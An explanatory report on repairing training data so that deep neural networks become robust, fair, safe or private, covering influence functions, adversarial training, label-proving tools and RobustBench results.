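# Can Repairing Training Data Make Deep Neural Networks Safe and Private?

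## Training data, trained networks and the properties people want from them

Data repair means changing a machine-learning model's training examples so that a model trained on them has a property its owners want. An engineer might delete mislabelled photographs or add pictures taken in fog, and then train as usual. This report concerns deep neural networks, which perform simple arithmetic in many layers and whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Such networks sort images, score loan applications and generate text. They also fail in characteristic ways: a tiny change to a picture can change how a network classifies it, two loan applicants who differ only in sex can get different decisions, and a language model can reproduce somebody's private details word for word.

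Repairing training data is attractive mainly because many of these faults start there. In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) argued that cleaning the data, the "root cause of error", works better than adjusting the training method or the finished model. Even if they are right, whether a cleaned dataset can guarantee anything depends on how training turns data into weights.

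### From a dataset to a set of weights

A classification network is trained on a dataset $D$ of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output $f_w(x_i)$ is from $y_i$, and training searches for weights $w$ that make the average loss small.

The search begins from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. At each step the computer draws a small batch of $b$ records, calculates which way each weight would have to move for the loss on that batch to fall, and moves it a little in that direction. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step as

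$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial\, \ell(f_{w_t}(x_i), y_i)}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weights left at the end are the trained network. This can take a while: Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a Google language model with a billion weights in 100,000 steps, each on a batch of roughly 518,000 stretches of text.

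The starting weights and the order of the batches are random. A random seed, a number given to the program, fixes both, so training is a function of the dataset and the seed, $w = \mathrm{Train}(D, s)$. A different seed gives different weights from the same data, and the effect can be large. Thudi and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker who controlled only the order of the records could stall learning or produce behaviour that the data did not contain. Even with a fixed seed, results can vary because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Anyone who claims that a repaired dataset yields a fair network should therefore say which seeds the claim holds for.

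### Repairing the data, repairing the model, checking the model

Data repair uses five operations:

- Remove: delete the blank frames from a wildlife camera before training a network to spot deer.
- Relabel: correct the mark on a genuine letter from the bank that somebody filed as spam.
- Reweight: count each rural applicant three times when a lender's files hold few of them.
- Add: put photographs of snowy streets into a driving dataset that a team collected in summer.
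- Replace: swap each patient's date of birth for the year alone.

If training minimises $\sum_i v_i\, \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i)$, where $v_i$ is the weight on record $i$, all five repairs change this sum. Removal sets $v_i$ to zero, and reweighting sets it to another value. Relabelling changes $y_i$, replacement changes $x_i$ and sometimes $y_i$, and addition appends new terms. Real projects combine these repairs. For VaultGemma, Sinha and colleagues filtered certain personal information out of the text and weighted their sources by quality, so a single document could appear up to seven times.

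A person or an algorithm can choose the changes to the training data. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) use an algorithm to find the smallest set of label changes that makes a newly trained model get a few trusted, hand-checked items right. Human experts then review the changed labels.

Model repair changes the trained network and leaves the dataset as it is. Methods listed in *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) include fine-tuning (a short extra round of training), editing chosen weights, and attaching a small "patch" network. Data repair and model repair overlap, because retraining on better data is listed under both. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-centred repair, model-centred repair, and repair of the training program itself.

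*Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, by Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, gives an early worked example of both. Their model was a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, that controlled a simulated car coming up behind a slower one. They required the chance that the car eventually slows down to exceed 0.8. The trained model did not meet this requirement, but it did after they shifted two of its parameters, by 0.3609 and 0.0601. They then required the chance to be below 0.1 instead. No permitted shift of the probabilities could achieve that, so they dropped records from the training data and retrained. A model checker (a program that tests such requirements exactly) confirmed that the new model met the requirement.

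Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, put the data version in general form. Given a dataset $D$ and a property $\varphi$, find the cheapest change to $D$ after which the trained model has the property:

$$\min_{D'} \ \mathrm{cost}(D, D') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Train}(D') \models \varphi$$

Here $\models$ means "has the property". The definition applies unchanged to deep networks, but the method is harder to apply. In a Markov chain, the trained probabilities can be written as an explicit formula in terms of the dropped records, which a solver can use. A deep network's weights result from thousands of noisy training steps, and nobody has a usable formula of this kind for them.

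Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, object that data-centred fairness repair often lacks provable guarantees. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) similarly objects that retraining on extra data is not guaranteed to fix the specific defect that prompted it. Measured results are more favourable to data repair. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 methods and found that those which retrain or adjust the whole model corrected more errors than those which edit single layers or neurons. Four of the six whole-model methods work by selecting or generating training data.

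A verifier takes a network and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in a stated set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. It doesn't change the training data or the weights, so an unfair network remains unfair, as Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction*. They cite a study of 25 classifiers in which the verifier found 19 unfair and was inconclusive on the other 6.

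### What the properties mean

Robustness means that the answer stays correct under small changes to the input. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a limit $r$ on the size of the change,

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r.$$

A robust network, for instance, still labels a photograph of a stop sign "stop sign" after any change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel. Some researchers instead define robustness as an average. You et al. define it as the probability of a correct answer on a slightly disturbed input. A network can score 0.99 on that measure and still violate the formula above for most of the inputs people check.

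Group fairness means that some statistic is equal between groups of people. The plainest version, which *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives under the name demographic parity, compares rates of positive decisions $\hat{Y} = 1$ across a sensitive attribute $S$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = 1).$$

One version of group fairness compares approval rates, so a lender meets it by approving 40% of men and 40% of women. Other versions compare error rates or accuracy. A network can pass one version and fail another, so a claim of group fairness means little without a named statistic.

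Individual fairness concerns pairs of people. Split each input into ordinary features $x$ and protected ones $s$, such as sex or race. Zhang and Sun then require

$$f(x, s_1) = f(x, s_2) \quad \text{for all } x, s_1, s_2.$$

A network is individually fair with respect to sex if changing "female" to "male" on an otherwise identical loan form never changes its decision, but this does not imply group fairness. If men in some town earn more, a network that ignores sex and decides on income alone treats identical forms identically and still approves more men. Individual fairness is also harder to check than robustness. As *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) explains, robustness is usually a claim about the inputs near one particular input, while individual fairness covers every pair of matching inputs in the input space.

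Safety, in the narrow sense that verifiers can handle, is a rule about inputs and outputs. For every input in a set $P$, the output must lie in an allowed set $Q$:

$$f(x) \in Q \quad \text{for all } x \in P.$$

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls it the field's oldest benchmark. One of its rules, as given in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), is that when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and much slower, the network must never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five possible advisories. The rules people care about are rarely stated in this form. Ghosh and colleagues mention a robot arm that must stay five metres from any human operator. That rule is about the arm's movements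 over time, so an engineer has to translate it into sets $P$ and $Q$ before anyone can check a network against it, and the translation can be wrong even if the proof is correct.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can matter. Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if they differ in exactly one person's record, and let $M$ be the whole randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a result. The definition, which GovTech's *Introduction & Core Concepts* explains for Singapore's public officials, is

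$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

for all neighbours $D, D'$ and every set $O$ of possible results. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding Anna's hospital record to the data changes the chance of any training result by a factor of at most about 1.1.

### Why nobody can read privacy off the weights

Robustness, safety and both kinds of fairness are properties of a single trained network, on a set of inputs or for a population of people. The weights and the inputs determine whether the network has these properties, though this may be hard to compute. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, defined by comparing what the procedure does on one dataset with what it would have done on another.

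Two imaginary procedures show the difference. The first ignores its data and always outputs the same weights $w^*$. The second outputs $w^*$ if Anna's record is present and all zeros if it is absent. The first is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = 0$, while the second always reveals whether Anna's record is present, so no finite $\varepsilon$ holds for it. Both output $w^*$ on a dataset that includes Anna, so inspecting those weights cannot show which procedure produced them.

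Something similar can happen with real training. Thudi and colleagues replaced batches that contained a given record with batches that did not, and got almost the same steps of gradient descent. They concluded that unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model, makes sense only as a claim about the algorithm, and they drew a parallel with differential privacy. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reports a later finding that an exact match is unrealistic because small rounding errors grow during training. This makes the substitution less effective in practice but does not affect the argument, because the definition still compares two datasets and a set of weights comes from only one.

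Inspecting a trained model can provide strong evidence of a leak, for example if the model outputs Anna's address. Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training samples and detected no memorised text. Their privacy guarantee comes from the training method, not from this test. They capped the influence of each example on every training step and added a measured amount of random noise, then used the size of that noise to calculate $\varepsilon \le 2$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. The guarantee also allows a tiny additive slack, $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so someone whose writing fills many sequences has weaker protection than $\varepsilon \le 2$ suggests.

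The noise is essential. A procedure with no randomness at all can satisfy the definition only by ignoring its data.

### Three strengths of "enforce"

Suppose a lender says it has enforced individual fairness. It may mean that it switched the applicant's sex on 10,000 test forms, and that the number of decisions this changed fell from 600 before a repair to 20 after it. That result is useful, but it covers only those forms, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, rightly places testing outside the formal guarantees.

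Or the lender may have drawn 10,000 fresh forms at random from the applicants it will serve, and found no changed decision. If the true rate of unfair decisions were $p$, the probability of finding none would be $(1-p)^{10000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ passes roughly 0.03%. The lender can then state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, which still allows up to 300 unfair decisions in a million. This statistical guarantee needs no access to the inside of the network and scales to very large networks, but, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) stresses, it depends on how well the sample represents those applicants.

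A proof shows that no form in the permitted range, sampled or not, gets a different decision when the sex changes. People who build verifiers take the difference between a proof and a probabilistic guarantee seriously. In the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, giving up earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But "verified" doesn't always mean proved, since *BEAVER* (2025) counts methods with only probabilistic guarantees as verifiers.

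Some properties suit one strength of guarantee better than another. Group fairness is about rates in a population that the lender knows only through samples, so a statistical guarantee is usually the strongest available. Differential privacy is defined in terms of probabilities, but its guarantee is a proof because the limit on those probabilities holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

Data repair turns $D$ into $D'$, and a network is then trained on $D'$ in the ordinary way. Does this change ensure that $\mathrm{Train}(D', s)$ is robust, fair or safe? If so, is the assurance a better score, a statistical guarantee or a proof, and which seeds $s$ does it cover? For privacy, the procedure $M$ includes the repair, so do repair and training together satisfy the inequality for all neighbouring datasets? Can a single repaired dataset provide all these properties at once?

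## Working out which training records to change

Choosing which records to change is hard because the property has to hold for the trained model, and only training shows what that model will be. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the choice as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other. Suppose the only permitted repair is to drop records, and let $p_i$ be 1 if record $i$ goes and 0 if it stays. With $w$ for the model's parameters, the problem is

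$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{p,\,w^*}\ & \lVert p \rVert^2 \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & M_{w^*} \models \varphi \\
& w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \big[R(D, p, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)\big] \\
& g(w) \le 0, \quad h(w) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The top two lines specify the smallest change to the data that gives the trained model $M_{w^*}$ the property $\varphi$. The third line is ordinary training, in which $w^*$ must minimise the loss $R$, with record $i$ counted $1-p_i$ times, plus a penalty $\lambda\Omega$ that discourages extreme parameters. The last line contains any other restrictions, such as requiring the probabilities of leaving a state to sum to 1. Without the third line, one could choose parameters directly to give the model the property, which would be model repair.

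### A case with an exact answer

In a Markov chain the inner problem has a simple solution, because the trained probability of a move is just its share of the recorded moves. Suppose a driving log contains 100 moves from one state. In 60 of them the car brakes and in 40 it doesn't, so the trained chain brakes with probability 0.6. An engineer wants at least 0.8. If each non-braking record counts with weight $1-p$, the requirement becomes

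$$\frac{60}{60 + 40(1-p)} \ge 0.8 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 0.625.$$

In whole records, that means dropping 25 of the 40 non-braking records, which leaves 60 braking moves out of 75. Relabelling 20 non-braking records as braking would also work (80 out of 100), as would adding 100 new braking records (160 out of 200). The algebra is the same whether or not the 40 records were mistakes, but relabelling accurate records would falsify the log.

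Requirements about a whole manoeuvre work the same way, with longer formulas. For the lane-changing car, the chance of eventually slowing down came out as

$$0.0001\,(1817 + 16700a + 9800b - 20000ab),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two shifts that model repair could make. With no shift the chance is about 0.18, so the trained model broke both rules (above 0.8 and below 0.1). Model repair probably couldn't get it below 0.1 because it could move just two parameters, while dropping records can move every probability estimated from them. The published case study doesn't say how much data had to go.

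In 2018 Ghosh and colleagues extended the method to Markov decision processes, which add a choice of actions and a reward to each state. Their example was a three-by-three grid of wireless sensors passing a message from one corner to the opposite corner. The trained model met a limit of 100 forwarding attempts without repair, and a limit of 40 after a small model repair. Data repair could meet a limit of 19, for which model repair had no solution.

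That last repair is a little alarming because it gives the failed forwarding attempts almost no weight. In the logs, 40% of attempts succeeded and 60% failed, so with relative weight $p$ on the failures, the trained success probability was $0.4/(0.4+0.6p)$. The solver returned $p = 0.00001$, which puts that probability at nearly 1. This is fine if the model sets how often a sensor forwards a message. But if the model describes radios that really do fail 60% of the time, the network still won't meet the limit, even though the repaired model does.

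### Why deep networks have no such formula

The exact approach extends a little beyond Markov chains. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model agree with trusted items. They assumed a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The gradient is zero at that point, so they could replace the training step with an equation and use calculus to find the direction in which the point moves when a label changes. However, they penalized disagreement with the trusted items instead of strictly requiring agreement, so the model can still get a trusted item wrong.

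A deep network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. The zero-gradient equation therefore doesn't hold exactly, and even if it did, many sets of weights could satisfy it. The random seed also affects which weights training produces.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the cost of this randomness explicit. Let $F(v)$ be some measurement of the network trained with record weights $v$, such as its loss on one photograph, and let $\hat F(v)$ be a prediction of it from the data alone. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

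$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat F(v) - F(v))^2\big] = \big(\hat F(v) - \mathbb{E}[F(v)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[F(v)].$$

A better prediction method shrinks the first term. The second comes from the seed, so no method that uses only the data can reduce it.

Trying every repair is infeasible, because $n$ records have $2^n$ subsets and each subset needs its own training run. Even one run per subset isn't enough, because results vary with the random seed. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples in turn from a small language model's training set of 1,024. This took 2,550 training runs, with 51 models for each of 50 seeds. Unless engineers use a separate technique that bounds the weights over many possible datasets at once, they have to estimate the effect of a repair.

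### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen if one record $z$ disappeared and training ran again. Removing $z$ from $n$ records lowers its weight in the average loss by $1/n$. If that change is small enough to treat as infinitesimal, the parameters move by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z)$, and the loss on a test input $z'$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

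The two gradients give the directions in which $z$ and $z'$ would move the weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A large positive score means that the model relies on $z$ to predict $z'$ correctly. A large negative score makes $z$ a candidate for removal. The scores can also help find biased records.

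The braking example shows how accurate the estimate is when its assumptions hold. The only parameter is the braking probability, $H$ is $1/0.6 + 1/0.4 \approx 4.17$, and a non-braking record has gradient $1/0.4 = 2.5$. The formula predicts that dropping one such record raises the probability by $2.5/(100 \times 4.17) = 0.006$. The true rise, from 60/100 to 60/99, is 0.0061. For 25 records, the formula predicts a probability of 0.75, but the true value is 0.80. An engineer using the formula to reach 0.80 would drop 34 records instead of 25. This error occurs even though the problem is convex, because the repair is large.

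In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) generalised the idea to a whole set of observed failures. They update the model briefly on correct answers to the failed cases, then look for training records that the updated model predicts less well than before. Those records conflict with the correct answers, so they are suspected of causing the failures. If the update is a single step of a particular kind, the method reduces to the influence function. They then erase the effect of the suspected records from the existing model, partly because retraining from scratch might produce a drastically different model and lose behaviour worth keeping.

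The estimates are much less dependable on deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared them with the results of retraining. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects (1 for identical rankings, 0 for chance) was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights during training and about 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined such experiments because they considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

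In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right training records for language models. They trained one model with all the sentences they could find containing a given grammatical construction or fact, and one without them, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. The sentences withheld from the second model should rank high in influence on those questions. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. The share was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", for which an ordinary keyword search scored 100%.

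The results for facts suggest that deleting sentences is an unreliable way to delete knowledge. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that one method ranked highest mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, on the facts that Wikipedia covered well. The filtered model newly got some facts right, which offset some of the losses, but it also still got many of the original facts right.

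### Following the training run backwards

The most accurate current methods no longer assume that training reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, fixes the seed so that the trained network depends only on the data, then differentiates through the whole training run. It works back from the finished network one step at a time, adding up how much each record's weight contributed at each step. This gives the exact rate at which the chosen measurement changes with each record's weight.

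They tested the method by deleting a random 1% of the training data, predicting the new loss, and retraining to check the prediction. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, which they only fine-tuned, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions are less accurate when up to 20% of the data is deleted because, as in the braking example, a rate of change gives only a straight-line approximation. The method also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the record weights, and many standard training routines don't.

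Calculating influence this way also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each test input, and a property such as fairness or robustness involves thousands of inputs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by combining predictions, because one backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many predictions as easily as a single one. A few well-chosen mixtures are enough to approximate the influence of every record on every prediction. The paper's two algorithms beat the alternatives given the same amount of computation, on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

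Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps. The running derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. When they capped the growth, the scores were finite but nearly useless, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

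For data repair, their most important finding concerns seeds. When they changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual text blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. A list of harmful records from one run is therefore close to worthless for the next, even if it was almost perfect for the first. Patterns across whole kinds of data did carry over. Worked examples, for instance, were heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Anyone who saw only the harmful list might have thrown them out, and when Lee and colleagues did so, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. (The worked examples shared the format of the test, which probably exaggerates the gap.)

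### Proving that the labels are right

If the effect of a repair on the network is so hard to predict, one alternative is to prove what a record's label should be. This is possible when fixed rules determine the correct label from the rest of the record. *CaDO* (Yu and Luo, 2026) repairs datasets used to train language models to reason about cause and effect. One record gives the chance of scurvy as 82% for patients who eat no citrus and 37% for those who do, and asks whether citrus lowers the risk. The risk is 45 percentage points lower with citrus, so the correct label is "yes", regardless of the label in the dataset.

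CaDO has a language model translate each question into a formal query without seeing the label. A causal engine, a program that applies the rules of causal inference, then computes the answer. The system changes a label only if three separate translations agree, the numbers in the query match those in the text, and rounding couldn't flip the result. Two further language-model checks can block the change but can't supply an answer. If any of these checks fails, CaDO doesn't change the label, but it may remove the record.

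Yu and Luo planted errors in 30% of the records in each of three datasets and hid the correct answers from the system:

| | CLadder | CauGym | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective records | 1,080 | 554 | 1,166 |
| Flagged records that were defective | 95.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Repairs applied | 514 | 253 | 1,166 |
| Repairs that were wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong labels among original records kept | 7.6% | 11.8% | 0% |

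This caution has drawbacks. On CLadder, CaDO fixed 508 defective records, but it removed another 344, kept 228 with a wrong label, and discarded 154 good records. It turned only 6 correct labels into wrong ones, however, compared with 77 for a language model acting as judge. Those 6 errors show the limit of the proof, which establishes that the engine's answer follows from the formal query but not that the query matches the English text.

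CaDO also doesn't prove any property of the network trained on the repaired data. Yu and Luo tested trained networks separately, by fine-tuning six language models on each dataset. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, CaDO's data gave significantly better accuracy than the strongest of five other cleaning methods, by up to 9.1 points. They also tried choosing among repair plans by fine-tuning a model on each, which worked no better than CaDO's fixed rules. Retraining the same model on the same CLadder data changed its score by more than a point, about as much as scores differed between the good plans.

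On CLadder, one of the six models scored 76.1% after training on the corrupted data and 94.4% after training on CaDO's version. It scored 96.7% after training on a clean copy, in which the engine had recomputed every label from the dataset's own hidden records, so even checking every label did not eliminate the model's errors.

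## Improving robustness by adding difficult examples

Adversarial training avoids having to predict what a repair will do. At each step, it searches for small changes to the training images that make the current network do badly, then trains on the changed images. This is replacement repair, except that the replacements depend on the network's weights and so change throughout training.

### Adversarial training, step by step

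The goal, as written by Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, is to make the loss small even after the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert \le r} \ell(f_w(x_i'), y_i)$$

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck, each 32 pixels square. The usual limit is $r = 8/255$ per colour value, so a value on the scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8.

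The inner search is gradient descent in reverse, applied to the image instead of the weights:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

For every colour value, the computer works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves it in that direction by $\alpha$, typically 2 levels. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has passed the limit back to it. The computer usually makes ten such moves. A value that starts at 100 and rises each time reaches 108 after four moves and stays there.

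The outer update is an ordinary training step that uses the altered image $x'$ with the original label $y$. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the search makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as usual.

If the inner search always found the maximum, a low enough loss would prove robustness on the training images. With the usual loss, $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class, any value below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the network chooses it. But ten gradient steps find a bad change, not necessarily the worst one. Even a proof for every training image wouldn't establish how the network behaves on new images.

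### Hard variants and observed failures

Many harmful changes differ from small pixel noise. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by far more than 8 levels, and the loss rises and falls irregularly with the angle, so following the gradient works poorly. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradient with a genetic search in a tool called Sensei. For each photograph, Sensei keeps a small population of candidate alterations, such as "rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels, shear by −0.15". In each pass through the data, it makes new candidates by changing one number or combining parts of two candidates. The network trains on the version with the highest loss, and the next search starts from the best candidates.

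Gao and colleagues tested 15 networks on five image datasets. They counted a test image as a success only if the network classified every tested combination of rotation, shift and shear correctly. The average success rate was 4.84% after ordinary training, 65.75% after training on random alterations, 75.33% after training on the worst of ten random alterations, and 79.89% with Sensei.

They also tried finding hard variants for a trained network, adding them to the dataset and retraining. On CIFAR-10 this gave 43.72%, compared with 70.70% for Sensei. Retraining lasted only five passes through the data, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a fixed set of hard examples goes out of date as the weights change, and a dataset repaired only once has the same weakness.

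Sensei requires engineers to specify in advance which alterations matter. After deployment, they more often have examples of failures but no formula for what caused them. In *DeepRepair*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020) started with 1,000 misclassified images that had one kind of corruption, such as fog. They used style transfer, which redraws one image in the look of another, to add that corruption to clean training photographs whose labels they knew. They then fine-tuned the network to classify the clean photographs correctly and to give similar predictions for the altered copies.

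The main test used the remaining failures of the same kind, so the unrepaired network scored zero by construction. Across 15 corruptions and three network designs, the repaired networks got between 35% and 80% of these images right. The main comparison was with AugMix, which used the same 1,000 failures but altered images only with generic operations such as rotation. On images with random noise, DeepRepair scored 55% to AugMix's 36% on the weakest design, but only 68% to 66% on the strongest. AugMix did better on at least eight of the 15 corruptions with the strongest design, so copying the style of the failures may add little to a good network.

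*Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes FSGMix, which uses a network's failures to choose how to alter its training images. For each failed image, FSGMix finds the blend of seven standard alterations that best helps the network classify it correctly, then applies similar blends to the training images. The repaired network still misclassified nearly three-quarters of unseen failures of the same kind. Its accuracy on them was 27.17%, compared with 26.30% for AugMix and 15.42% for fine-tuning without alterations.

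Collecting more real images is another option, but someone has to label them. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) worked with a maker of in-car sensors on networks for tasks such as detecting where a driver is looking. Their simulator rarely produced faces turned far to one side, so a network could score well on average and still fail on them.

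Their method, HUDD, computes a heatmap for each failure that shows how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. It then groups failures with similar heatmaps. An engineer who looks through a group may notice, for example, that one eye is hidden in every picture. HUDD then searches a large unlabelled collection for images close to these groups. Engineers label only those images and then retrain the network. Across six networks, accuracy rose by up to 30.24 percentage points.

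Some groups need a different remedy, such as a second camera at another angle. According to *HUDD* (2022), a later description of the tool, retraining of this kind also lets engineers show that they took steps to improve safety, which helps them comply with regulations. This is evidence about the engineers' process and doesn't establish that the retrained network satisfies a safety property.

### The best scores and what they cost

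RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after all of them. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
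| Adversarial, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row, by Bartoldson and colleagues, tops the leaderboard. Much of the progress since 2018 has come from adding data. Adversarial training tends to overfit, and robustness on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. Extra images reduce this overfitting, and a diffusion model (a type of image generator) can supply them without new photographs. In results compiled by Huang and colleagues, a network trained without synthetic images had a robust accuracy of 55.27%. A similar network reached 63.35% with one million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million, though the network given 20 million also trained for six times as long.

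The top network trained on 500 million images, each only 32 pixels wide, with one real photograph for every seven synthetic images. It used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of smaller networks to see how robustness grows with network size, data and image quality. They estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times more, and that robust accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much computation was used.

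They attribute the 90% ceiling to altered images that no longer show what the label says. Three team members and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered test images that the best network got wrong and judged 727 invalid. In some, a horse had become unrecognisable, and others clearly looked like a different animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. The study is small and the researchers were judging their own benchmark, but it shows a fault in the formal definition of robustness. The definition requires the original answer everywhere within the limit $r$, even where that answer has become wrong, so a network that satisfied it perfectly would misclassify some images.

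Using the same data better also helps. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to learn from the diffusion model's images and imitate its internal features. Their classifiers reached 72.03% on CIFAR-10 with a sixth as many synthetic images as the top entry, and 56.42% on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, with a limit of 4/255. On a harder set of small images, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%.

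### Why resisting known attacks is not a proof

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust on an image, because the altered image is a counterexample. The top network is therefore not robust on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. On the other 7,371, four search procedures found no counterexample, but one may still exist, so the network's score of 73.71% is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. A better attack could lower it.

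This has happened to other entries. A defence called MeanSparse modifies a trained network to filter out small variations in its internal signals. Its developers applied it to the top network, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 75.28%, which would have been a record. But RobustBench also accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence, and one of these lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. The defence had apparently made harmful changes harder for the standard attacks to find, but no rarer. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

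Defences that add randomness when the network makes a prediction are especially hard to judge. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports 56% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small classifier built on a diffusion model's features. Huang and colleagues found that a defence of the same type relied heavily on this randomness, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially under a test designed to account for it. RobustBench excludes randomised defences for this reason.

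A proof instead gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. One small network on the leaderboard, from 2020, has been proven robust on 32.24% of the test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy is between these figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

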